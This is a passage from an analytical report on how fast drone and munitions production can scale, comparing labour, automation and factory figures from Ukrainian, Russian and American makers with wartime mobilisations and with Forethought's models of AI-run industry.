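The multiplier of five is a guess, and some evidence suggests it is too low. In *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026), Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone maker BlueBird Tech, says that even a single assembler needs a manager, quality control, research and development, a warehouse and a proper workspace. Neros had 16 employees at the start of 2025 and about 125 roughly a year later, according to an interview published by StationLM. C4ISRNet (2025) reported that the company was making about 1,500 drones a month in July 2025. At an hour each, those drones would have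 needed only about nine full-time workers. Some of the other employees were no doubt designing new models or preparing for larger orders, and a bigger company could spread their work over more drones.

Tsybulko also underestimated the factory capacity needed. He allowed for six to eight motor plants to make 80 million motors a year, but that output would take about 67 plants the size of Ukraine's Motor-G. He estimated 150,000 to 170,000 square metres of floor space in total. Neros is building towards a million drones a year in a plant of about 23,000 square metres, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). At that output per square metre, 20 million drones a year would need about 460,000 square metres.

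Ukraine's dispersed sites are much smaller. Zarubin said they employ 30 to 50 people each and take three to four months to find and fit out. If Tsybulko's 50,000 to 60,000 people all worked at sites of that size, Ukraine would need 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

Wages are a small part of a drone's cost. BlueBird sells a 10-inch FPV drone for about $360. At a hypothetical $5 an hour, half an hour of assembly would cost $2.50, and Tsybulko's six to seven hours for the whole supply chain would cost $30 to $35, at most a tenth of the price. American wages are several times higher, but an hour of work is still a small expense compared with the $2,000 to $5,000 that the Pentagon pays per drone.

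Ukraine lacks people with particular skills. RBC-Ukraine's *We just have to survive* reports that some manufacturers struggle to hire specialists because of problems with military recruitment offices. Zarubin called the industry overheated and said that pay had risen sharply since 2024. Assemblers are easier to find, and Fox News met former students and office workers building drones around the clock at a workshop in western Ukraine. Demydenko told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal that new workers on Vyriy's line reach the expected speed sooner because each has to learn only a few small steps.

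### Alabuga's workforce

Russia staffs its largest drone factory with people who have few other choices and houses many of them on site. DroneXL, citing Coda Story, CNN and other outlets, reports that Alabuga Polytech, the zone's vocational college, recruits students aged 14 and 15 straight from ninth grade. In July 2025 the Russian military channel Zvezda showed teenagers building and coating Geran-2 airframes and installing electronics. The plant has also recruited young women from African countries, offering subsidised housing and starting pay of about $550 a month. CNN and the Institute for Science and International Security documented cases of managers confiscating passports to stop workers from leaving.

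Satellite images support the reports of a large workforce. Bermudez and colleagues counted 67 finished housing blocks, enough for about 20,000 people, with covered walkways leading from some of them towards the factory. Work on two more large housing projects had begun by early 2025. In November 2025, HUR claimed that Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Korean workers by the end of the year, to work shifts of at least 12 hours for about $2.50 an hour.

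The images fit HUR's claim but cannot show who lives in the buildings, and Bermudez and colleagues say the nature and extent of any North Korean role remain unknown. HUR also said the workers would go to enterprises in the zone, and the drone plant is not the only one there.

Twelve-hour shifts let a plant run around the clock with two crews, instead of the three needed for eight-hour shifts. This saves on recruitment and dormitories, though tired workers probably make more mistakes. Vyriy raised output per worker by reorganising the job, which Alabuga could also do.

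Alabuga seems to use far more labour per drone than Fire Point, the Ukrainian maker of long-range drones. If all 20,000 residents made drones, and the plant made the 5,500 a month reported in the press, each drone would take 3.6 worker-months. Fire Point would need about 0.6, by its own figures. The real gap is very probably smaller, since some residents must work elsewhere and some beds may be empty.

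Both companies make many of their own parts. Zvezda presented Alabuga as making its own engines, airframes and electronics. In Euromaidan Press' *In Russia’s Alabuga and Kupol factories workers glue together death*, Oleg Katkov, editor of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, instead described basic workshops where people glue and assemble ready-made Chinese components. Zvezda had a reason to make the plant look advanced, and Katkov had a reason to make it look crude, but both described a great deal of handwork.

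Cheap labour explains the Geran's low price, as DroneXL claims, only if the plant uses very many workers per drone. At Fire Point's ratio of workers to output, a drone takes about 107 hours of work, so paying $20 an hour instead of $2.50 would add less than $2,000 to a drone that costs $50,000 or more. At 3.6 worker-months per drone, it would add about $11,000.

### How automated the plants are

Handwork also dominates at Fire Point. DroneXL reports that the company has about 3,700 employees at more than 50 sites, up from about a dozen people in November 2022. OKDiario's *A Ukrainian drone maker went from zero to 100 long-range drones*, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, describes workers sanding and hammering airframes that reportedly contain wood. Fire Point does machine its engines, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Fire Point Establishes In-House Production of Engines for Long-Range Drones*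 reports that the company makes 80 of the 82 components itself. Making silencers in-house cut their price from €400 to just over €70 but added to the payroll.

Fire Point's claim of 200 drones a day looks high given its staff and prices. At about $55,000 each, a year's output would be worth $4 billion, which is nearly $1.1 million per employee and more than a quarter of the $12–15 billion that Ukraine's state budget can spend on domestic arms in a year. Foreign donors may pay for some of the drones, and the FP-2 model may be cheaper, but 200 a day could also be a peak rather than a daily average. Fire Point's co-founder, Denys Shtilerman, says that it could quickly double or triple output. Tripling output by the same methods would mean hiring about 7,400 more people, unless the company has a large reserve of idle workers.

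Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, deliberately avoids heavy automation. Its chief business development officer, Mykyta Rozhkov, told Business Insider that it makes up to 20 small design changes a month and a major upgrade every six months, according to UNIAN's *Украинская компания Frontline Robotics меняет представления НАТО о производстве оружия*. He said that automating a line means freezing the current version of the product. A missile could also destroy an expensive machine that the company would struggle to replace, whereas people working by hand can move to another building.

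Yet the same company, Frontline, has a joint factory near Munich with the German firm Quantum Systems that was announced as Europe's first "fully automated" industrial production line for Ukrainian drones, according to Scroll.media's *Our Drones Are Modern And Adaptive*. RFE/RL's *Everyone Wants Ukraine's Drones* found about 60 employees there, most or all of them working 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week. The plant expects to make 10,000 drones a year, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Germany to host small-drones production line for Ukrainian forces*, and to have 200 employees by 2027, according to BGR's *This German-Ukrainian Plant Claims It Will Build Over 10,000 Drones A Year*. That would be about 42 hours of work per drone. These are reusable cargo and bomber drones that take longer to build than an FPV drone, but a fully automated line would need far fewer than 200 people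 to make 10,000 of them a year.

A hypothetical example shows why Rozhkov's reasoning holds for small plants. Suppose each major redesign costs $1 million in new tooling and comes every six months. A plant making 10,000 drones a year would pay $200 per drone for retooling, and one making a million would pay $2. At Ukrainian wages, Vyriy's half-hour of assembly also costs about $2, so robots would save little money there even at a million drones a year. In California, where that half-hour might cost $15 or more, robots would be worth buying at a much lower volume.

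Neros was making about 1,200 drones a week in August 2026, up from 1,500 a month 13 months earlier, so its output doubled about every seven months. It aims to make 10,000 a month by the end of 2026 and a million a year by 2028. The first goal has slipped by a year. In July 2025 the company wanted to reach that rate by December, according to Chapman's *Silicon Valley’s $4 billion gamble on defense manufacturing*. Its chief executive, Soren Monroe-Anderson, told Chapman that the supply chain was the hard part. At an hour per drone, making a million drones a year would take only about 500 assemblers, so labour is unlikely to stop Neros from meeting its targets.

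Anduril, the largest of the new American weapons firms, is building a factory called Arsenal-1 in Ohio. Chapman described it and a planned shipyard as "software-operated" megafactories that could make tens of thousands of weapons. But Anduril's 2025 plan had about 4,500 people working at Arsenal-1, in at least nine buildings, on drones, missiles and small fighter jets. The software would schedule and track their work. Becca Wasser, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, called such companies untested and questioned whether they could scale up production.

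| Plant or company | Output | Staff | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Point | about 200 long-range drones a day | about 3,700 | Company claims, March 2026 |
| Frontline–Quantum, Germany | 10,000 drones a year | about 60, rising to 200 by 2027 | Output is a plan; the 60 comes from a reporter's visit |
| Neros | about 1,200 FPV drones a week | about 125 some months earlier | Company figures |
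| PDW, United States | up to 5,000 FPV drones a month | not given | Company's stated capacity, reported by Manufacturing Today (2025) |
| Arsenal-1 | "tens of thousands" of weapons, together with a shipyard | about 4,500 | Plans, July 2025 |

Automation has gone furthest in making parts. Despite his doubts, Tsybulko expected 500 to 800 robotic positions in his hypothetical industry, for mounting chips on circuit boards, soldering, testing and packing. These tasks are identical each time, and a board's design can stay the same when the rest of the drone changes. Placing soft wires inside a frame is harder for a machine because no two wires lie the same way.

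### AI in the factory, and what a test would have to show

AI could weaken the case against automation by making robots easier to retrain. A supplier interviewed by Robotics & Automation News (2026) argued that reprogramming costs used to make automation worthwhile only in stable, high-volume production, and that AI reduces the work of adapting to each change. He was describing his own market and had a commercial interest in the claim, but his account of the old problem matches Rozhkov's.

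In January 2025, the *International Journal of Extreme Manufacturing* published a more ambitious proposal by researchers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the National University of Singapore and two American universities. Their system would combine AI with 3D printing. Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* explains its four layers. One collects data from sensors, simulations and past jobs. Another uses language models to work out solutions, and a third carries them out on machines. In the top layer, AI agents choose which of the robots' skills to use next and learn from the results. Bingbing Li, one of the researchers, said he hoped to cut human operation to "close to zero", with experts supervising the robots and helping them deal with surprises.

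The proposal is a design for future factories, and Defense One gives no speeds, costs or error rates for it. It also reports that robots still lacked human dexterity and that China leads the market for the sensors and actuators they need. An American plant that replaced workers with robots would therefore replace one dependence on China with another. A 3D printer can make a drone's frame, but the motors, battery cells and chips would still have to come from factories like those that supply drone makers now.

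None of the makers' figures above comes from a controlled test either. Vyriy changed the layout, the division of labour and perhaps the design of its drones, so its gain cannot be credited to any one of them. A fair test of AI planning would give a model and a team of process engineers the same drawings, machines and deadline, have workers carry out both plans, and count the working parts, the scrap and the hours. To test fault-finding, both would diagnose the same broken machines. A robot test should measure how often the robot finishes an assembly without help, how long it takes, and how long engineers need to set it up again after a design change. Setup time matters most for drones, because a robot that matches a human for speed but needs two weeks of retraining after each change would be idle most of the time at Frontline.

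### Which steps AI could speed up

Without such results, the best guide is how makers describe their own work, and on that basis AI could probably help soonest with design. Frontline's engineers work on 20 changes a month, and according to DroneXL, Fire Point has gone through seven generations of navigation system since the war began. Much of that work is software, circuit layout and drawings. AI could also redesign drones so that people can build them faster. Neros says it designed its drone for volume production from the start. As with new circuit boards, test flights would still take time. UNIAN reports that weapons can become obsolete within four to eight weeks, so responding to a new kind of jamming a week sooner would help a good deal.

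Vyriy raised output per worker roughly three or four times without robots, if its figures are right, by dividing the work differently and removing queues. Demydenko explained that a drone might be worked on for two minutes and then wait two hours for the next worker. An AI that watched the line could spot such delays and rebalance the work each time the design changed, which is close to what Forethought expects AI to do for human workers. But a factory that has already removed its queues has much less to gain from better planning.

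Purchasing may offer the largest savings for a Ukrainian firm. Zarubin said that components from China can take up to six months to arrive, including one to three months in the factory's queue and, for bulky goods such as batteries, three at sea. Chinese factories also close for the New Year holiday. Manufacturers pay before production starts, often with private loans at 2 to 7 per cent a month. On a drone that costs $500 to make, borrowing the full amount adds $10 to $35 a month, several times what Vyriy's assembly would cost at $5 an hour. AI could shorten the wait by forecasting demand, comparing suppliers and placing orders earlier, but it couldn't shorten the voyage.

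AI could do part of the inspection. At Vyriy the inspector sends a faulty drone back to the person who built it, who corrects the mistake at once. A camera and a trained model could check for loose connectors or a wrongly mounted motor at every station rather than only at the end, though someone would still have to fly a sample of the drones. Only about a tenth of the people on Vyriy's line work in inspection, so AI would save little labour there, and the main benefit would be fewer faulty drones.

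Workers still mount motors, fix wiring, glue airframes and sand wings by hand. To replace one of Vyriy's nine assemblers, a robot would have to do that person's step within three minutes every time and learn a new version whenever the design changed. It would free a worker whom the company can train quickly, but the engineers who are hardest to hire would have to set it up.

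## Past mobilisations as a guide to how fast output can grow

Figures from single plants cannot show how fast a whole industry would grow if a government, or an AI system with a government's money, suddenly wanted far more of its product. Denain and Rivière used past surges in production to estimate how many robots the world could build if robots could do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited and money no obstacle. Their study covers humanoid and four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. Its human baseline excludes AI managers and, for the most part, robots that build robots, so any extra speed from them would be on top of the baseline.

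They compared the annual multiplier before and after a demand shock for six products. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
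| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". This range compares annual output multipliers, not growth rates. US fighter output was growing by 25 per cent a year before the shock and by 180 per cent a year after it, so the annual multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8, or about 2.2 times, while the growth rate rose about sevenfold.

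Multiplying a product's current annual growth multiplier by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives the range of its growth after a shock. World drone output doubles about every 33 months, which is an annual multiplier of 1.29. By this method, the multiplier after a shock would be between 1.8 and 2.8, and output would double every 8 to 14 months.

### Aircraft in the Second World War

American aircraft production is the best documented of these surges. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists the number and weight of aircraft accepted each month. The table adds up these monthly figures for 1941 to 1943. The number for 1944 comes from Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, and the weight from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

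| Year | Aircraft | Multiplier | Airframe weight, million pounds | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 19,455 | – | 89 | – |
| 1942 | 47,805 | 2.5 | 316 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,901 | 1.8 | 761 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101 | 1.4 |

Aircraft output grew faster by weight than by number because factories moved from small trainers to heavy bombers. Growth slowed every year on both measures, but the 1944 slowdown is probably weak evidence of what the factories could do, since the industry had been shedding workers since late 1943. In Ukraine, by contrast, the number of drones grew much faster than the value of sales.

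Between 1940 and 1944, according to *The Production Record*, annual aircraft output by weight rose 45-fold, the workforce perhaps 16-fold and floor space perhaps 12-fold. The official historians credit new production techniques above any other factor. Their own numbers suggest that hiring mattered more, since output per worker rose only about 2.8-fold. But the two are hard to separate, because assembly lines let companies employ many unskilled people whom they could not have trained in time as all-round aircraft mechanics.

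Workers also got faster with practice. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of work for each B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Republic cut the hours for its P-47 fighter from 22,200 to 9,100 over the same period. An FPV drone takes an hour or so to assemble, so practice and better layouts can save far less labour per drone. Drone makers also need far fewer recruits than the aircraft industry did, which employed about 2.1 million people at its peak in late 1943.

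The shortage most relevant to AI was the shortage of managers. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study which found that one of the main limits on the speed of this expansion was the time companies took to add managers and get them working together. An AI system that could supervise hundreds of new plants as competently as an experienced manager would have removed part of that delay. The companies also lacked engineers, and many small firms were unwilling to take subcontracts until the government cut back civilian production.

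Experience in mass production did not always transfer. Ford built an assembly line for B-24 bombers at Willow Run, Michigan, modelled on its car plants. Ford started producing later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected, though by 1944–45 Willow Run had become the prime example of aircraft mass production. AI 2027's comparison with the conversion of car factories should allow for such delays.

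Aircraft makers also struggled with constant design changes, much as drone makers do. They asked the government to freeze designs, but each theatre of war needed different equipment. The Army Air Forces kept the lines running on standard models and sent finished planes to separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A drone industry could similarly mass-produce a basic model and leave radios or software to smaller workshops, though it would do some of the work twice.

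### Artillery shells since 2022

American shell production grew slowly after a demand shock, despite a large budget. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States made about 14,000 shells a month of the standard NATO calibre, 155 millimetres. The Pentagon aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025 but had reached only 36,000 by March 2026, according to an inspector general's report summarised in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Output therefore grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells between February 2022 and September 2025.

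Nearly all of the growth in the Army's 155mm shell output came early. By July 2025, output had been stuck at 40,000 a month for almost a year (Minadeo, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, 2025). Either production then fell, or the two figures measure slightly different things. In June 2025, an Army official still expected to miss the target of 100,000 a month by only a few months (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025).

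Making a shell begins with forging a hollow metal body, which another plant fills with explosive. Army Times (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that the bodies are "the limiting factor" in reaching the goal. Four plants were supposed to make them:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
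| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

These figures, from Breaking Defense, add up to 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Filling the shells may therefore also have limited output, or some of the bodies may not have been filled yet.

The new Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and was supposed to be highly automated. It opened in May 2024, 18 months after the Army placed the order, but by March 2026 it had not made a single shell body that met the specification. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, explains that the contractor, a General Dynamics subsidiary, bought machines for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt them to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. The machines were available immediately, and officials expected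 adapting them to be quicker than ordering new ones. General Dynamics is now replacing the machines, reportedly with $200 million of its own money.

Army officials called the plan "high-risk, high-reward" and went ahead to save time, so ignorance was not their main problem. An AI planner might have judged the machines more accurately, but it could reasonably have made the same choice under the same deadline.

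Under the revised plan, Mesquite will make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers another 9,000 by December 2028. The 71,000 planned at the three older plants bring the total to 100,000 a month, more than three years late. The Army also expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but that capacity will be of little use until there are enough bodies.

European makers did much better. Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold* quotes NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, as saying that Europe's annual capacity for artillery ammunition had grown sixfold in two years and would reach two million rounds by the end of the year. The article's opening sentence describes this as production, not capacity. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Europe was making more than two million 155-millimetre shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's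 *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026).

If Europe started from about a third of a million, as Rutte's numbers imply, combined American and European output rose roughly fivefold in four years, multiplying by about 1.5 each year. This rate is a little below Denain and Rivière's 1.7. The combined figure mixes capacity with output, and Europe accounts for nearly all of the increase.

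Russia grew faster than either. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* puts Russian output at about 7 million rounds in 2025, more than 17 times the 2021 level, so output doubled about once a year. This count is broader than the Western one because it includes mortar rounds, rockets and tank ammunition. The service attributes the growth in 2022 and 2023 mainly to bringing idle capacity back into use, and later growth to heavy investment.

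Russia could restart idle plants and Ukraine had spare drone workshops, but the United States had to build or refit its plants for making shell bodies. This difference in idle capacity at the start probably explains much of the difference in early growth. Russia's supply chain still has a weak point that spending has not fixed, because a single plant makes the acid mixture used in much of its gunpowder.

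### Does the 1.4 to 2.2 range hold up?

Two of Denain and Rivière's six cases fall outside their own range. Drones, at 1.2, are below it, and synthetic rubber, at 4.7, is far above it. Rubber is easier to exclude, because the United States was creating an industry from almost nothing and took four years to do it. Excluding drones is harder to justify, because the estimate is partly about drones.

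The top of the range depends on US fighters alone. A table on Fandom, a wiki site, lists 4,036 fighters in 1941, 10,721 in 1942, 23,621 in 1943 and 38,848 in 1944. Output therefore grew by factors of 2.7, 2.2 and 1.6, an average of 2.1 a year. Denain and Rivière's 2.8 is higher than any of these, so they probably started counting earlier, when output was very small. Using 2.1 instead of 2.8 lowers the fighter ratio from 2.2 to 1.7 and narrows the range to 1.4–1.7.

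Other choices bias the estimate downwards. US tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year in the "before" period, which suggests that rearmament had begun, so the ratio of 1.7 understates the effect of the war.

The method also gives higher estimates for products that are already growing quickly. Production of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives 5.1, faster than any of the six industries grew after its shock. Growth of 130 per cent a year may already reflect strong demand and heavy investment, in which case a shock would add less.

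Denain and Rivière say that the faster growth rates can last for years as long as demand does. Demand did last in their wartime cases, but the rates fell. The annual multiplier for the number of American aircraft produced fell from 2.5 to 1.8 to 1.1, and Ukraine's multiplier for all drones fell from 2.75 in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025. An estimate that compounds the first year's rate for three years will usually be too high. The choice of cases could add to the error, since people remember the mobilisations that succeeded. US shell production, which grew by a factor of 1.26 a year, would have been one of the slowest cases in the table if listed separately.

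### World drone output and Ukraine's

The drone row is labelled as world FPV production, but it very probably covers drones of all kinds. Its multiplier of 1.32 is almost the same as the 1.29 for total drone output. Ukraine's armed forces alone received about 1.8 million more FPV drones in 2025 than in 2024. An increase of that size would be 32 per cent only if the world had made 5.6 million FPV drones in 2024, nearly twice what Ukraine and Russia together appear to have made.

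World drone output grows slowly because it starts from a large civilian industry that the war did not affect much. Ukraine's output rose by 82 per cent in 2025, but the extra 1.8 million drones added only about 15 per cent to a world total of roughly 12 million.

Ukraine's output figures are the better guide for an AI system that directed production in one country and could still buy parts abroad, because they show how quickly assembly can expand when a much larger parts industry supplies it. The yearly multipliers since 2023 are the best measure of this growth, since Ukraine's pre-war output was too small to be a meaningful baseline.

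Neither Ukraine's figures nor the world figures are a good guide to how fast the whole world could multiply its output. Ukraine's are too high because its assemblers could get parts from a bigger industry, whereas in a worldwide expansion motor and propeller factories would have to grow as fast as assembly. The world figures are too low because they record a shock that reached only part of the market. Aircraft and shells are closer comparisons, since their makers had to expand forging, machining and engine production along with final assembly.

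### Building and converting factories

The time needed to build a new factory sets a minimum delay before output can rise much above its existing trend. Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think that 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is usual, and that equivalent projects elsewhere typically take two years or more. The halls at Russia's Alabuga drone plant took 16 to 21 months from the start of construction to operation.

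Where construction is slow, converting an existing factory is faster than building a new one. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its 280,000-square-metre plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. In China, a new building can be ready just as quickly, so conversion saves little time.

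These times end when a plant opens or makes its first trial products, which can be long before it produces in volume. Mesquite opened after 18 months and was still making nothing usable 22 months later. Tesla already knew how to build its car when it went to Shanghai, but the Mesquite contractor was working out a new process on unfamiliar machines. A factory for a new weapon might be more like Mesquite, and an AI that could simulate the process in advance would probably save more time on getting the process to work than on constructing the building.

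Drone production partly avoids the delay. Denain and Rivière point out that Ukraine's FPV makers started in small workshops, without conventional factories, and passed two million drones a year. However, those workshops bought many of their parts from Chinese factories that were already running.

Drones also need much less floor space than larger robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant can make about one humanoid robot per square metre per year, based on the planned output of a factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics, which they discount by 40 per cent. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 10 million square metres, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Making 100 million drones a year would take only 2.3 million square metres at the output per square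 metre that Neros plans for its Californian plant. Both estimates rest on production targets that the companies have not yet met.

### Projections for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that a massive demand shock arrives at the end of 2027 and use past cases to estimate that, three years later, production of drones and wheeled robots would reach 150 to 600 million a year. The drone part of that range can be reproduced by assuming that output keeps doubling every 33 months, which takes it from 16 million in 2025 to about 26.5 million by the end of 2027. Three years of growth at an annual multiplier of 1.8 then brings it to about 155 million, and at 2.8 to about 600 million. With the drone row's own ratio of 1.2, the same calculation gives only 95 million.

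(They also extrapolate present trends, without a shock, to about 312 million drones in 2031. A 33-month doubling time would put that year's output at only 73 million, so the larger number is probably closer to a running total of drones built.)

In their final judgement, they also considered factories and parts, and concluded that propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit drone production. The third column below shows how fast output would have to grow each year after the shock.

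| Drones a year, end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's view | Multiplier needed each year | Similar growth in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 million | Achievable without especially hard limits | 1.6–2.0 | Soviet tanks (1.9); Ukraine's drones in 2025 (1.8) |
| 300–500 million | Ambitious but physically plausible | 2.2–2.7 | US aircraft by number in 1942 (2.5) |
| 1 billion | Hard | 3.4 | US aircraft by weight in 1942 (3.5) |

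Growth over three full years is a fairer test because it includes the slowdown. American aircraft production rose about fivefold by number and twelvefold by weight from 1941 to 1944. Ukraine's drone output will have risen nearly ninefold from 2023 to 2026 if it reaches the expected 7 million. The same growth from 26.5 million drones would give 130 million, 325 million and 230 million a year respectively. The achievable range therefore looks sound, and possibly cautious at its lower end. Reaching half a billion would require the entire world to increase output faster than both the wartime United States and Ukraine, which could import its parts.

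The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Denain and Rivière assume production will reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from past cases would then give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, but Denain and Rivière consider only 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of full production.

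Precision gearboxes account for most of the remaining gap. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a gearbox trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 gearboxes. Load-bearing joints such as thighs use planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Denain and Rivière's parts list includes six per humanoid, so present supply would allow about 500,000 robots a year. An FPV drone needs no gearboxes because its motors turn the propellers directly.

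Gearbox makers could expand, since they work to micrometre tolerances and need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise gearbox output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would use up much of that gain. Tesla's current humanoid design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers followed it, the number of gearboxes per robot could triple or more. Even after such a shock, human workers would probably still assemble most of the world's drones in 2030.

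## Models of industry run by AI

Denain and Rivière's projections assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Other writers have tried to estimate how much faster industry would grow with AI in charge and robots doing the work. No industry has ever run without people, so these estimates rely on indirect evidence such as wages, national accounts, the weight of a car factory and the breeding rate of insects.

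### A tenfold gain from directing workers

Forethought published its model as a rough research note and warned readers about its methods and conclusions. The model starts with a one-time rise in physical output while people still do the manual work and AI directs them. Forethought multiplies three factors:

| Source of the gain | Reasoning | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 2 |
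| Better-run firms | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average | 3 |
| More manual workers | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to manual jobs | 2 |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10. In a summary added when it posted the note on an online forum, Forethought wrote that the gain could come within a few years.

Some of the evidence from real factories fits the factor of 3. Vyriy says it raised output per worker three- or fourfold by dividing drone assembly into steps, and output per worker in the American aircraft industry rose 2.8-fold between 1940 and 1944. But the first two factors probably overlap, since good workers are one reason the best firms are productive. Vyriy has also already achieved its gain without AI.

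A bigger problem is that better workers don't make machines run faster. A furnace melts steel at the same rate whoever runs it, and a machine that winds motor coils has a top speed. Doubling the number of manual workers would help only if they also had the tools and buildings they needed. The tenfold figure is therefore more plausible for handwork, such as drone assembly, than for the plants that make the parts.

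### How fast robots could copy themselves

Once robots can do all physical work, growth depends on how long the stock of robots takes to double. The world's most recent doubling took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how much shorter this could become, and both assume today's machines and unlimited cheap AI to control them.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and machines, they would replace themselves in:

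$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

(Forethought's page prints these sums in billions and, in its table, the ratio upside down, but its examples use the ratio the right way up.)

The 2.1-year figure assumes that new machines stand idle until the whole stock has doubled. If each machine started work as soon as it was built, growth would compound and the doubling time would be about 1.4 years. But some output has to replace worn-out equipment, and factories also buy electricity, ore and transport from industries whose equipment is not part of the $5.4 trillion. Both factors would lengthen the doubling time.

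Forethought lengthens the estimate a little because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing machinery, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. It then assumes that superhuman management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to roughly a year or less. Without that assumption, the estimate would stay at about two years, so the result depends heavily on a guess about how much AI would improve a factory.

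The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and expert direction would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in about five months.

Forethought considers five months too short, because the $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory's cost. Owners normally spread that cost over ten years or so, but an industry that doubles every year needs a whole new factory for each year's growth. A hypothetical split shows the size of the effect. Suppose that $30,000 of the robot's cost pays for factories and machines that last ten years, and $70,000 pays for everything else. If the industry doubles every *T* years, the factory share rises to $30,000 × 10/*T*, and the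 robot has to earn the total within *T* years:

240,000 × *T* = 70,000 + 300,000/*T*

The solution is *T* ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months, three times the simple payback time.

Building factories quickly also costs more, so Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate back to about a year or less, because AI would replace the skilled staff whose pay may account for half the cost of a robot. Forethought gives this method less weight than the comparison of output and capital.

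The published conclusions do not quite agree on the initial doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year" and the forum summary at about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". Over three years, a stock of robots would grow eightfold if it doubled every year, but only twofold if doubling took three years.

The doubling time would then shrink as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought uses experience curves, which show how many times production must double before a product's cost halves. It takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole, and Forethought expects between one and five for robots. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the following three nine months. The stock would be 512 times its original size in a little over five years.

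Forethought proposes that AI-run industry could at most double every few days or weeks, based on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which take about six weeks. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill again discuss the case for weekly doubling, along with the limits that natural resources might set. Such speeds would need machines that nobody knows how to build, and slow progress in any one kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

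### AI 2027's robot economy

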